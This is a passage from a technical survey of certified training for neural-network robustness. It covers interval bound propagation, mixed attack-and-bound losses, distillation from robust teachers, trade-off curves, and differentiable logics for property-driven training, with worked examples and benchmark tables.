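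Emmanouilidis and colleagues propose a faster method and report 45.7% at radius 1. The method calculates the radius by dividing a margin by the Lipschitz constant of a pretrained image encoder, but they use CLEVER to estimate that constant from sampled points. The estimate can be lower than the true constant, which makes the radius too large. Their figure is therefore not strictly a certified accuracy, and it shouldn't be ranked alongside the others without a proven upper bound on the constant.

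Even a genuine certificate at radius 1 covers only tiny changes when every pixel can change at once. A 224 by 224 color photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, so the largest box that fits inside a ball of radius 1 lets each number change by at most about 0.66/255, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

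## Training a network so that it can be verified

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points an attack finds, but it does little to tighten the bounds that a verifier computes. Certified training includes such bounds in the loss, so the network learns to be both accurate and easier to bound. A verifier still checks the finished network.

### Bounding the worst-case loss

Adversarial training minimises the loss at an attacked input, a lower bound on the highest loss in the perturbation set. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead. It computes a lower bound on the margin, for example with IBP, and applies the loss to that bound. Since the loss rises as the margin falls, the result cannot be below the maximum:

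$$L(m_{\text{attack}}) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{C}_\epsilon(x)} L(m(x')) \;\le\; L(m_{\text{bound}})$$

With two classes, the loss is $L(m) = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$. With more classes, the program bounds the difference between the correct class's score and each other class's score, then uses all of these bounds to compute the cross-entropy.

For the two-input network at radius 0.4, the attack's margin of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.644, and IBP's lower bound of −0.7 gives a loss of 1.103. The true lowest margin is 0.1, so the attack's loss equals the worst-case loss, and IBP's loss is higher only because its bound is loose.

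Training can lower the upper bound by making the network more robust or by making the bound tighter. Suppose it can change only one number, the weight $w$ of $x_1$ in both neurons, which starts at 1:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, w x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, w x_1 - x_2)$$

At the attacked input $(1, 0.1)$, both neurons are active and the two $w x_1$ terms cancel. The margin there stays at 0.1 when $w$ changes a little, so adversarial training does not change $w$. IBP bounds the neurons separately, so it does not account for the cancellation. Its lower bound on the margin is $0.1 - 0.8w$, so IBP training reduces $w$.

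| Weight $w$ | Margin at the unaltered input | True lowest margin | Bound from IBP | Bound from linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.05 |
| 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.02 |

At $w = 0.1$, IBP proves the specification because the network has become easier to bound, not more robust. Its true lowest margin has fallen slightly, and its margin at the unaltered input has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5. In a real network, adjusting thousands of weights in the same way lowers standard accuracy.

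### IBP training and its schedule

Gowal and colleagues introduced the modern form of IBP training. Starting at the full radius tends to fail, because the intervals of an untrained deep network widen at every layer. The loss is then enormous, and the quickest way to reduce it is to shrink the weights until the network hardly responds to its input. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the usual remedy, which introduces the bounds gradually:

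1. Warm-up: train on unaltered images with the ordinary loss, often for a single epoch (one pass through the training images).
2. Ramp-up: raise the radius from 0 to its target over many epochs. In the original method, the loss during this phase is $\kappa L(f(x), y) + (1 - \kappa) L_{\text{IBP}}$, and $\kappa$ (kappa) falls from 1 to 0.
3. Train at the full radius for the remaining epochs, with smaller and smaller steps.

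If the weights stayed fixed, the IBP loss of the two-input network would rise from 0.341 at radius 0 to 0.474 at radius 0.1 and finally to 1.103. The first version of the method needed hundreds of ramp-up epochs. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up by choosing initial weights that slow the growth of the intervals and by penalizing wide intervals early in training. De Palma uses both techniques and, for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, trains for 160 epochs, including 80 of ramp-up.

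IBP training is fast, taking about twice the computation of ordinary training, but it produces inaccurate networks. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, the IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had 67.49% standard accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy. Adversarially trained networks of the same architecture reach about 88% standard accuracy.

### Why looser bounds often train better

A tighter bound should help, since less of the loss would come from error in the bound. CROWN-IBP aims for this with moderate computation, using IBP for the hidden neurons and linear bound propagation only for the final margin. For the two-input network, this gives the bound of −0.05 and a loss of 0.718, much closer to 0.644 than IBP's 1.103.

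On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues' CROWN-IBP network had 32.59% certified accuracy, compared with 35.28% for IBP, at almost the same standard accuracy. Researchers have repeatedly found that training with the loosest relaxation gives the best results, which they call the paradox of certified training.

The table shows that the tighter bound isn't in itself a worse training objective. Starting from $w = 1$, training on linear bounds would raise $w$, because a larger $w$ makes the second neuron active in more of the box and shrinks its triangle. At $w = 1.25$ the linear bound is positive, and the margin at the unaltered input is still 0.9. IBP training, by contrast, reduced that margin by almost half. The difficulty with tight bounds seems to be minimising them in deep networks.

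*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an analysis in which Jovanović and colleagues attribute the problem to discontinuity. CROWN's rule for choosing the line below an unstable ReLU can make its bounds discontinuous. Suppose training has added a constant $c$ to the second neuron's sum in the original network, so that over the box the sum ranges from $c - 0.3$ to $c + 1.3$. If $c$ is slightly above −0.5, the interval extends further above zero than below, so CROWN uses slope 1 and its lower bound on the score of B is about −0.7. If $c$ is slightly below −0.5, CROWN uses slope 0 and the lower bound is 0.1. A tiny change in $c$ can therefore move the bound by about 0.8, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. IBP's lower bound is 0.1 in both cases.

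Tight bounds can also be very sensitive to the weights. The slope of the upper line, $u/(u - l)$, depends on the neuron's interval $[l, u]$, which depends on all the earlier weights. The backward calculation multiplies these slopes across layers, so the gradient may approximate the loss well only for very small steps. IBP uses sums of absolute weights and a ReLU at each layer, so its loss changes more predictably.

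Melis and colleagues mention another explanation, which is that training with IBP tightens a network's IBP bounds relative to its true behaviour, while training with other relaxations doesn't. The two-input network behaves this way too. IBP's error is 0.8 at the start, falls to 0.04 at $w = 0.1$, and rises to 1.0 at $w = 1.25$.

The paradox depends on the radius and the tuning, however. When Kaulen and colleagues gave each method the same number of tuning attempts, CROWN-IBP reached 76.33% standard and 60.94% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 69.18% and 55.99% for IBP. They also tuned how far CROWN-IBP moves from linear bounds to plain IBP bounds during the ramp-up. It did best at 2/255 when it kept a substantial share of the linear bounds, but at 8/255, where more neurons are unstable, it needed nearly all of the final weight on the IBP bounds.

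### Losses that mix attacks and bounds

Since about 2023, the best training methods for ReLU networks have combined adversarial attacks with interval bound propagation (IBP). A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the IBP bounds contribute to the training loss.

SABR, from Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a smaller box:

1. Attack the network to find a point $x_{\text{adv}}$.
2. Move from there to the nearest point around which a box of radius $\alpha\epsilon$ still fits inside the original box.
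3. Compute the IBP loss for the small box.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ on the two-input network, the attack finds $(1, 0.1)$ and the centre of the small box moves to $(1, 0.3)$. The box is then $0.8 \le x_1 \le 1.2$, $0.1 \le x_2 \le 0.5$. The first neuron outputs at least 0.9 and the second at most 1.1, so the IBP margin is −0.3 and the loss is 0.854.

CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues published together in 2024, keep the full box and take an average. CC-IBP averages the margins before applying the loss, and MTL-IBP averages the losses:

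$$L_{\text{CC}} = L\big((1 - \alpha)\, m_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, m_{\text{IBP}}\big)$$

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1 - \alpha)\, L(m_{\text{attack}}) + \alpha\, L(m_{\text{IBP}})$$

At equal weights, CC-IBP uses a margin of $(0.1 - 0.7)/2 = -0.3$, which gives a loss of 0.854. MTL-IBP averages the two losses instead, which gives $(0.644 + 1.103)/2 = 0.874$. MTL-IBP's value is never lower than CC-IBP's, because the loss is convex. SABR agrees with CC-IBP here for every $\alpha$, because this network's IBP bound changes linearly with the size of the box. In a deep network, SABR and CC-IBP generally differ.

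None of these mixed losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, since a counterexample may lie, for instance, outside SABR's small box. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because the proof comes from the verifier, which checks the full box after training.

All three losses are expressive, a term that De Palma and colleagues introduced for losses that meet these conditions:

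- At $\alpha = 0$ the loss equals the adversarial loss, and at $\alpha = 1$ it equals the IBP loss.
- For values in between, it lies between those two losses and rises continuously with $\alpha$.

An expressive loss therefore lets the user choose any compromise between adversarial and IBP training. Raising $\alpha$ makes the network easier to verify but lowers its standard accuracy, and certified accuracy is usually highest at an intermediate value. Melis and colleagues measured this for their own method on TinyImageNet with eight values of $\alpha$ from 0.0005 to 0.05. As $\alpha$ fell, standard and AutoAttack accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

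The best values of $\alpha$ can be small. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma uses 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.01 can matter a lot in a deep network, where IBP bounds may be extremely loose. If the attack's margin were 2 and the IBP bound −100, $\alpha = 0.01$ would lower the mixed margin to 0.98.

A small $\alpha$ also leaves more work for the verifier. In the results Kaulen and colleagues list for the original MTL-IBP networks, fast incomplete methods proved robustness on 51.35% of the images at 2/255. Branch and bound, which divides a question into cases and bounds each one, raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, where $\alpha$ was much larger, branch and bound raised the share only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

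### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks have better standard accuracy than certified ones, so De Palma used them as teachers in knowledge distillation, where one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). His method, CC-Dist, adds an imitation term to the CC-IBP loss. This term compares the two networks' features, meaning the outputs of the last hidden layer.

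The teacher has the same architecture as the student, and its weights stay fixed. Let $t_i$ be its $i$-th feature on the unaltered image. For the student, the program computes the feature $h_i$ at the attacked image and the IBP bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$ over the whole box. It mixes them with the same $\alpha$ as in CC-IBP:

$$\underline{h}_i = (1 - \alpha)\, h_i(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, l_i, \qquad \overline{h}_i = (1 - \alpha)\, h_i(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, u_i$$

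It then penalises the end of this interval that is further from the teacher's feature:

$$L_{\text{CC-Dist}} = L_{\text{CC}} + \frac{5}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big\{(\underline{h}_i - t_i)^2,\; (\overline{h}_i - t_i)^2\big\}$$

where $n$ is the number of features. Suppose the two-input network is the student, and the teacher's features at $(1, 0.5)$ are 1.5 and 0.5, exactly the same as the student's. The student's features at the attacked input are 1.1 and 0.9, and the IBP intervals are $[0.7, 2.3]$ and $[0, 1.3]$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixed intervals are $[0.9, 1.7]$ and $[0.45, 1.1]$. Each has one end at distance 0.6 from the teacher's feature, so the sum is $0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$. The student thus has to keep its features close to the teacher's throughout the box, and agreement on the unaltered image isn't enough.

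De Palma trained networks with and without the imitation term, using the same code, and averaged six runs of each. ImageNet64 is a version of ImageNet with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Data set and radius | Standard accuracy, CC-IBP | Standard accuracy, CC-Dist | Certified accuracy, CC-IBP | Certified accuracy, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
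| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the difference in certified accuracy is smaller than the uncertainty of the means. In the other three settings, the 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy don't overlap, so the gains are probably real, but they are small. At 2/255, about one more image in a hundred is certified and nearly two more are classified correctly.

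The teacher has to be robust. When a single CC-Dist run at 2/255 used an ordinary teacher, standard accuracy barely changed, but certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below the 63.50% achieved without a teacher. On TinyImageNet, De Palma also tried an 18-layer residual network as the teacher. Its standard accuracy was 3.7 points higher than the usual teacher's, but the student's standard and certified accuracy both fell. That teacher had trained for only 30 epochs instead of 100, so the test doesn't rule out that a larger teacher could help.

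Distillation also takes more computation. Training took almost 70% longer on TinyImageNet, including the time to train the teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the extra training time was modest, but the estimated time to verify the test set rose from about 20 hours to 30.

### AD-CERT

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, uses the teacher more simply. It replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP with a comparison of class probabilities:

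$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The first term of the AD-CERT loss trains the student to give the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original. The IBP term doesn't involve the teacher. Melis and colleagues prove that the first term has the same gradient as adversarial training in which the teacher's probabilities replace the label. Cross-entropy with an ordinary label keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the first term is lowest at a finite margin. If the teacher gives A 71% and B 29%, the best margin for the student at the attacked image is $\ln(0.71/0.29) \approx 0.9$, and a larger margin raises the term. AD-CERT isn't strictly expressive, because at $\alpha = 0$ it doesn't reduce to the usual adversarial loss.

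AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet. These figures are 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than those from De Palma's first CC-Dist run in the same settings, but AD-CERT's standard accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. SortNet, which relies on a special architecture, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, well above both.

Melis and colleagues also ran both methods with the same teacher, training program and verifier. At 2/255, AD-CERT had 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-Dist had 59.80%. This gap probably overstates AD-CERT's advantage, because the shared settings were chosen for AD-CERT and De Palma's own CC-Dist networks average 64.43%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. The evidence is better at 8/255, where they trained three networks with each method. AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified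 accuracy, above De Palma's six-run mean of 35.05% for CC-Dist, and 53.76% standard accuracy, below his 55.18%.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Which of the two is better depends on how much standard accuracy one would give up to certify more images. Kaulen and colleagues argue that reporting one tuned setting per method hides this tradeoff, and they propose comparing Pareto fronts instead. A method's Pareto front consists of the settings for which no other setting improves standard or certified accuracy without lowering the other.

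To find the fronts, they ran three automatic searches of 100 trials for each method, varying the learning rate, the schedule, the training radius, the attack and the method's own weights. Running branch and bound on every network would have taken too long, so the searches measured certified accuracy with fast incomplete methods. They then applied α,β-CROWN to a selection of the best networks. For these networks, the ranking from the fast methods matched the α,β-CROWN ranking fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.76.

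The table compares one setting from each new front with Mao and colleagues' earlier setting for the same method. The last two rows show the single runs of the distillation methods. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255, earlier | CIFAR-10, 2/255, after the search | TinyImageNet, earlier | TinyImageNet, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49%, 55.99% | 69.18%, 55.99% | 26.77%, 19.82% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
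| CROWN-IBP | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% | 28.44%, 22.14% | 30.82%, 22.20% |
| SABR | 77.86%, 63.61% | 80.15%, 64.44% | 30.58%, 20.96% | 42.10%, 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55%, 64.60% | – | 43.78%, 27.88% | – |
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | – | 40.06%, 28.19% | – |

Better tuning changed some results far more than a new loss did. On TinyImageNet, it raised SABR's standard accuracy by 11.5 points and its certified accuracy by 6.5. Another setting on SABR's Pareto front reaches 40.61% standard and 28.86% certified accuracy, which beats AD-CERT on both measures without a teacher. Measuring how much the teacher adds would require a similar search for CC-Dist and AD-CERT.

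On the fronts for the smaller radii, SABR is generally best for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. One IBP setting there has 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy. Compared with CC-Dist's six-run mean, its certified accuracy is about the same and its standard accuracy is 2.6 points lower. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP-based methods have made little progress at large radii.

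These figures are optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues and De Palma, like most researchers in this area, chose their settings by accuracy on the test images. A search over hundreds of networks will favour some that happen to do well on those images. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search for CIFAR-10 and chose settings on a fifth of the training images instead, the new fronts were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Setting those images aside may also have left fewer for training, which would explain part of the drop.

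### Choosing the settings

Someone training a network for verification has to make several choices that affect one another. A sensible order is the following:

1. **Radius.** Take it from the specification, and train at that radius or slightly above it. Kaulen and colleagues found that a somewhat larger training radius often raises certified accuracy. If the training radius is too small, the verifier finds many proofs at that radius but few at the specified one. If it is too large, standard accuracy stays low even when $\alpha$ is small.

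2. **Architecture.** CNN-7 is the usual starting point, and its layers are easy for verifiers to handle. If the network is too small, it does badly even on the training images. If it is too large, many images survive every attack but the verifier runs out of time on them. In preliminary tests at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues found the wide CNN-7 strong over the whole curve, but the standard version supplied more than half of SABR's front. It is also worth checking early that the verifier supports every layer. De Palma's branch-and-bound program supported neither the 18-layer residual network nor a CNN-7 with a different activation function, so he could test those only with incomplete methods.

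3. **The weight α.** For CC-IBP, reasonable starting values are 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 0.5 at 8/255 and 0.005 for TinyImageNet. Train several networks around the starting value. If $\alpha$ is too low, empirical robust accuracy is high but certified accuracy is far below it. If $\alpha$ is too high, the two are close together, but both are low and so is standard accuracy. Before running the full verifier, Melis and colleagues looked at the share of unstable neurons and the share of images that IBP alone could certify. A network with many unstable neurons and almost no IBP proofs probably needs a larger $\alpha$.

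4. **Verifier.** Run attacks first, then IBP, then linear bounds, and use branch and bound only on the images that remain. If the verifier is too weak, a stronger one or a longer time limit settles many of the undecided images in a small sample. If neither helps, the network itself is too hard to verify, and raising $\alpha$ or choosing a smaller architecture is more promising. For comparing settings, a short limit is often enough: Kaulen and colleagues got the same CIFAR-10 fronts with 100 seconds per image as with 1,000. If an attack finds a counterexample in a box that the verifier reported as proved, the verifier or the query has a bug.

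5. **Final selection.** Plot standard against certified accuracy for all the trained networks, using images that none of them trained on, and pick the point that suits the application. Retrain that setting with a few different random seeds, because some of the settings on Kaulen and colleagues' fronts lost their place when they did this. Then measure the chosen network once on test images that played no part in any of these choices.

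## Turning the specification into a training loss

Adversarial training and certified training, as described so far, aim at class robustness, so their losses need a right class for every input. Many specifications don't define one. Property 3 of ACAS Xu forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, but allows any of the other four advisories. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for translating the comparisons, "and"s and "or"s in such a formula into arithmetic. This gives a loss that falls as the network comes closer to satisfying the formula. Property-driven training minimises this loss together with the ordinary one.

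### DL2

Fischer and colleagues introduced DL2, short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics, in 2019. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, restate its rules. Writing $[\![\varphi]\!]$ for the loss of a formula $\varphi$, the main ones are

$$[\![a \le b]\!] = \max(0,\, a - b), \qquad [\![\varphi \text{ and } \psi]\!] = [\![\varphi]\!] + [\![\psi]\!], \qquad [\![\varphi \text{ or } \psi]\!] = [\![\varphi]\!] \times [\![\psi]\!]$$

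The loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the formula is true. A sum of such losses is zero only if every term is zero, and a product is zero if any factor is. DL2 has no rule for "not", so any negation must move inwards until it reaches a comparison, where "not $a \le b$" becomes "$b < a$".

Suppose the specification for the two-input network requires a margin of at least 0.2 throughout the box of radius 0.4. The attack finds a margin of 0.1 at $(1, 0.1)$, so the DL2 loss is $\max(0,\, 0.2 - 0.1) = 0.1$. If training can change only the constant in the score of B, the derivative of the loss with respect to that constant is 1. One update with a learning rate of 0.2 lowers the constant from 0.1 to −0.1, which raises the margin at that point to 0.3. The loss there is then zero, so further updates at that point change nothing, whereas cross-entropy would keep decreasing as the margin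 grew.

The rule for "or" is more awkward because it makes the strength of the training signal depend heavily on the scale of the outputs. A network satisfies Property 3 if at least one of the other four outputs is lower than the one for "clear of conflict", so the loss is a product of four terms (leaving aside a small extra penalty for ties). If each of the four outputs is too high by 0.1, the loss is 0.0001 and its derivative with respect to any one of them is 0.001. If each is too high by 2, the loss is 16 and the derivative is 8.

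### Gödel logic

Fuzzy logics give each formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training can minimise 1 minus that degree. In Gödel logic, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees and "or" takes the larger.

A comparison of two real numbers has to be scaled to fit between 0 and 1. For positive numbers, Affeldt and colleagues give $a \le b$ the degree $1 - \max\big(0, \frac{a - b}{a + b}\big)$. The requirement $0.2 \le m$ with a margin of 0.1 then has degree 2/3, a loss of 0.33. Writing the same requirement as "the score of B plus 0.2 is at most the score of A" gives $1.2 \le 1.1$ at $(1, 0.1)$, which has degree 0.957, a loss of only 0.043. DL2 gives a loss of 0.1 for both forms because it uses only the difference between the two numbers.

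Gödel logic also scores an "and" only by its least satisfied part. If two requirements have degrees 0.5 and 0.6, improving the second doesn't change the loss. DL2 sums the losses of the parts, so improving either one lowers the total.

### "For all inputs" still needs an attack or a bound

These rules give a loss at one input, but a specification covers every input that meets its condition $P$. Property-driven training handles "for all" as a maximum:

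$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[\, L(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x' \,:\, P(x')} [\![Q]\!]\big(f_\theta(x')\big) \Big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the logical loss. The maximum is as hard to compute as for class robustness, so training programs usually approximate it with PGD. Adversarial training is the special case where $P$ is the box around a labelled image, $Q$ requires the correct class to score highest, and the loss for $Q$ is cross-entropy.

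A program could also apply the translation to provable bounds, as certified training does with cross-entropy. For the margin requirement of 0.2, IBP's lower bound of −0.7 gives an upper bound of 0.9 on the DL2 loss throughout the box, and the linear bound of −0.05 gives one of 0.25. An upper bound of zero would prove the specification. A loss of zero at the attacked points shows only that the attack found no violation, so a verifier is still needed to prove the specification.

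DL2's loss can even disable the attack. At $(1, 0.5)$ the margin is 0.9, so the loss for "margin at least 0.2" and its gradient are both zero, and PGD started there never moves. Only the strip with $x_2$ below 0.15 has a non-zero gradient, and it fills a sixteenth of the box, so most random restarts would fail as well. The effect is the same as gradient masking, except that the tester's loss causes it. Without the $\max(0, \cdot)$, the loss at the start is $0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7$ and its gradient is $(0, -2)$, so the attack moves straight to $(1, 0.1)$.

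### Training for one definition and verifying another

In an early test from 2021, Casadio and colleagues examined whether training a network to meet one definition of robustness also makes it meet another. They used networks with 30 hidden neurons and two datasets, Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey images of clothing, and German traffic signs. They trained some networks with the ordinary loss alone and others with an added DL2 loss for one of three definitions. They then used Marabou to try to prove that the networks met the definitions for 200 test images at radius 0.1.

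| Images | Definition verified | Ordinary loss only | Trained for strong classification robustness | Trained for ε-δ robustness | Trained for Lipschitz robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Class robustness | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Clothing | ε-δ robustness | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Traffic signs | Class robustness | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Traffic signs | ε-δ robustness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 97.0% |

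Training for Lipschitz robustness, the stronger definition, produced better ε-δ robustness than any other method, including training for ε-δ robustness itself. Casadio and colleagues conclude that one should train for a stronger property than the one to be verified. But the constants they chose may explain much of this result. They used $\delta = 10$ and $L = 10$, so at radius 0.1 the Lipschitz loss allows the output to change by at most 1, a tenth of what the ε-δ loss allows. A network trained with $\delta = 1$ would have been a fairer comparison.

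Training for strong classification robustness hardly improved class robustness, probably because these networks had no softmax, so a raw score above 0.52 for the correct class doesn't guarantee that it is the highest score.

Casadio and colleagues used this substitute because class robustness contains an argmax, which has no useful gradient. A simple way to avoid the argmax is to compare the correct class's score with each other class's score separately, as in a VNN-LIB query, and translate each comparison with a differentiable logic.

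### A general framework

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to input conditions other than boxes around data points. The user gives a lower and an upper bound for each input coordinate, and a modified PGD keeps each coordinate within its bounds. The user writes the output condition once with generic operators and then chooses the logic. The program balances the two losses during training.

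They first trained a network for ε-δ robustness on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.05$:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Specification holds at random points | Specification holds at attacked points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30% | 85.64% | 0.49% |
| With DL2 | 96.96% | 98.08% | 92.38% |
| With a fuzzy logic | 86.27% | 99.15% | 92.18% |

Networks trained with the two logics did equally well under attack, but those trained with the fuzzy logic lost 13 points of standard accuracy. A network that gives the same output for every image satisfies ε-δ robustness, so training with too much influence from the logical loss can produce a useless network.

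The other case was a controller for a gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. From six measurements, the controller chooses where to put the drone's centre of mass, a number between 0.181 and 0.193. One property requires this number to stay between 0.184 and 0.19 when the drone is close to its planned path and at a suitable angle. Under attack, the ordinary network violated this property every time. After training with DL2, the property held at 95.31% of attacked points, compared with 82.81% after training with Gödel logic. For a Lipschitz property, DL2 did worse than a fuzzy logic, with 71.88% against 93.75%. All the reported shares are multiples of 1/64, so they probably come from 64 test points, and small differences between logics mean little.

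The controller also became less accurate. With DL2, its typical error on the first of these properties rose from about 3% to 9% of the output range. Flinkow and colleagues did not run a verifier on any of these networks, so their figures measure only resistance to attack. They also had to simplify the drone's original properties, because these make the allowed height depend on the horizontal position, which separate intervals for each input can't express.

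### What a good translation needs

Researchers disagree about which features of a translation matter most. One candidate is soundness, which requires the loss to indicate satisfaction exactly when the formula is true. DL2 meets this condition, but Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic does not. Its "or" adds the two degrees of truth and stops at 1, so two half-true statements make a completely true one, and the loss then gives training no push to improve either.

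People who care mainly about optimisation want smooth gradients. Varnai and Dimarogonas, who designed a logic for robot control in 2020, proposed a property called shadow-lifting, which requires that improving any part of an "and" improves the whole. Gödel logic lacks this property, but their logic, called STL after Signal Temporal Logic, achieves it with a smooth formula that gives the most weight to the worst part.

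Logicians want the loss to obey algebraic laws, so that equivalent formulas have the same loss. Associativity means the grouping in "A and B and C" doesn't matter. Idempotence means "A and A" has the same value as A. DL2 lacks idempotence, so an author who states a requirement twice doubles its weight in training, perhaps without noticing.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no "and" can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once. A short argument shows why. Writing $\wedge$ for the operation, associativity and idempotence give

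$$a \wedge (a \wedge b) = (a \wedge a) \wedge b = a \wedge b$$

If conjunction is associative and idempotent, then $a \wedge (a \wedge b) = (a \wedge a) \wedge b = a \wedge b$. With shadow-lifting, $a \wedge t$ strictly increases with $t$, so two values of $t$ that give the same result must be equal, and therefore $a \wedge b = b$. The same argument from the other side gives $a \wedge b = a$, so $a$ and $b$ would always have to be equal. Gödel logic gives up shadow-lifting, DL2 gives up idempotence and STL gives up associativity.

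Affeldt and colleagues checked such claims in Rocq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. They proved that DL2 and four fuzzy logics obey the laws of a residuated lattice, the structure logicians use for reasoning with degrees of truth. For DL2, they had to make additions, including a new rule for "implies". They also proved shadow-lifting for DL2, for STL and for product logic, a fuzzy logic in which "and" multiplies. The original proof for STL had covered only one of two difficult cases. Their own earlier pen-and-paper work also had a mistake in how it scaled fuzzy comparisons to the range from 0 to 1.

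They regard DL2 and product logic as the most promising for anyone who wants both algebraic laws and useful gradients. However, the proofs cover only the translation rules and don't show that either logic trains better networks.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

In May 2026, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, proposed a logic (QLL) that keeps associativity and shadow-lifting and comes close to idempotence. Its loss can be any real number, and zero or less counts as true. The comparison $a \le b$ becomes $a - b$, without DL2's cut-off at zero. The connectives are smooth versions of the maximum and the minimum:

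$$[\![\varphi \text{ and } \psi]\!] = \tfrac{1}{p} \ln\!\big(e^{p u} + e^{p v}\big), \qquad [\![\varphi \text{ or } \psi]\!] = -\tfrac{1}{p} \ln\!\big(e^{-p u} + e^{-p v}\big)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the losses of the two parts. The larger the number $p$, the closer the results are to the true maximum and minimum. Suppose $p = 5$, one requirement falls short by 0.1, and another holds with 0.3 to spare. The loss of the "and" is then 0.125. About 88% of the gradient goes to the violated requirement and 12% to the other, so training concentrates on the violation without ignoring the rest. Stating a requirement twice adds only $\ln 2 / p$ to its loss.

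The soundness theorem for QLL holds for the exact maximum and minimum, but it can fail with the smooth "or". If two alternatives both fail by 0.05, the smooth "or" with $p = 5$ is about −0.09, which would count as true. The smooth "and" doesn't have this problem because it is never below the exact maximum.

The comparison used small convolutional networks trained with each logic, and Marabou was run on a random sample of test images, with 30 seconds per query. The table shows class robustness on MNIST at radius 0.2, averaged over five training runs. One attack used the same logic as training, and the other used QLL's loss for every network.

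| Training | Standard accuracy | Survive the attack with their own logic | Survive the attack with QLL | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

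So the choice of logic can greatly change the verified share, at least for small networks. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points for QLL's 46.0%. The Gödel and product networks look the most robust in the table when judged by attacks with their own logic, but Marabou proved nothing about them. Product logic's algebraic laws and shadow-lifting evidently weren't enough to make its networks verifiable.

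Another specification, strong classification robustness, isolates the effect of DL2's cut-off at zero. It is a single comparison with no connectives, so STL and QLL give it the same loss. Both reached 93.4% verified satisfaction on MNIST at radius 0.1, compared with 24.2% for DL2. The specification used raw scores, so these proofs don't show that the correct class scores highest.

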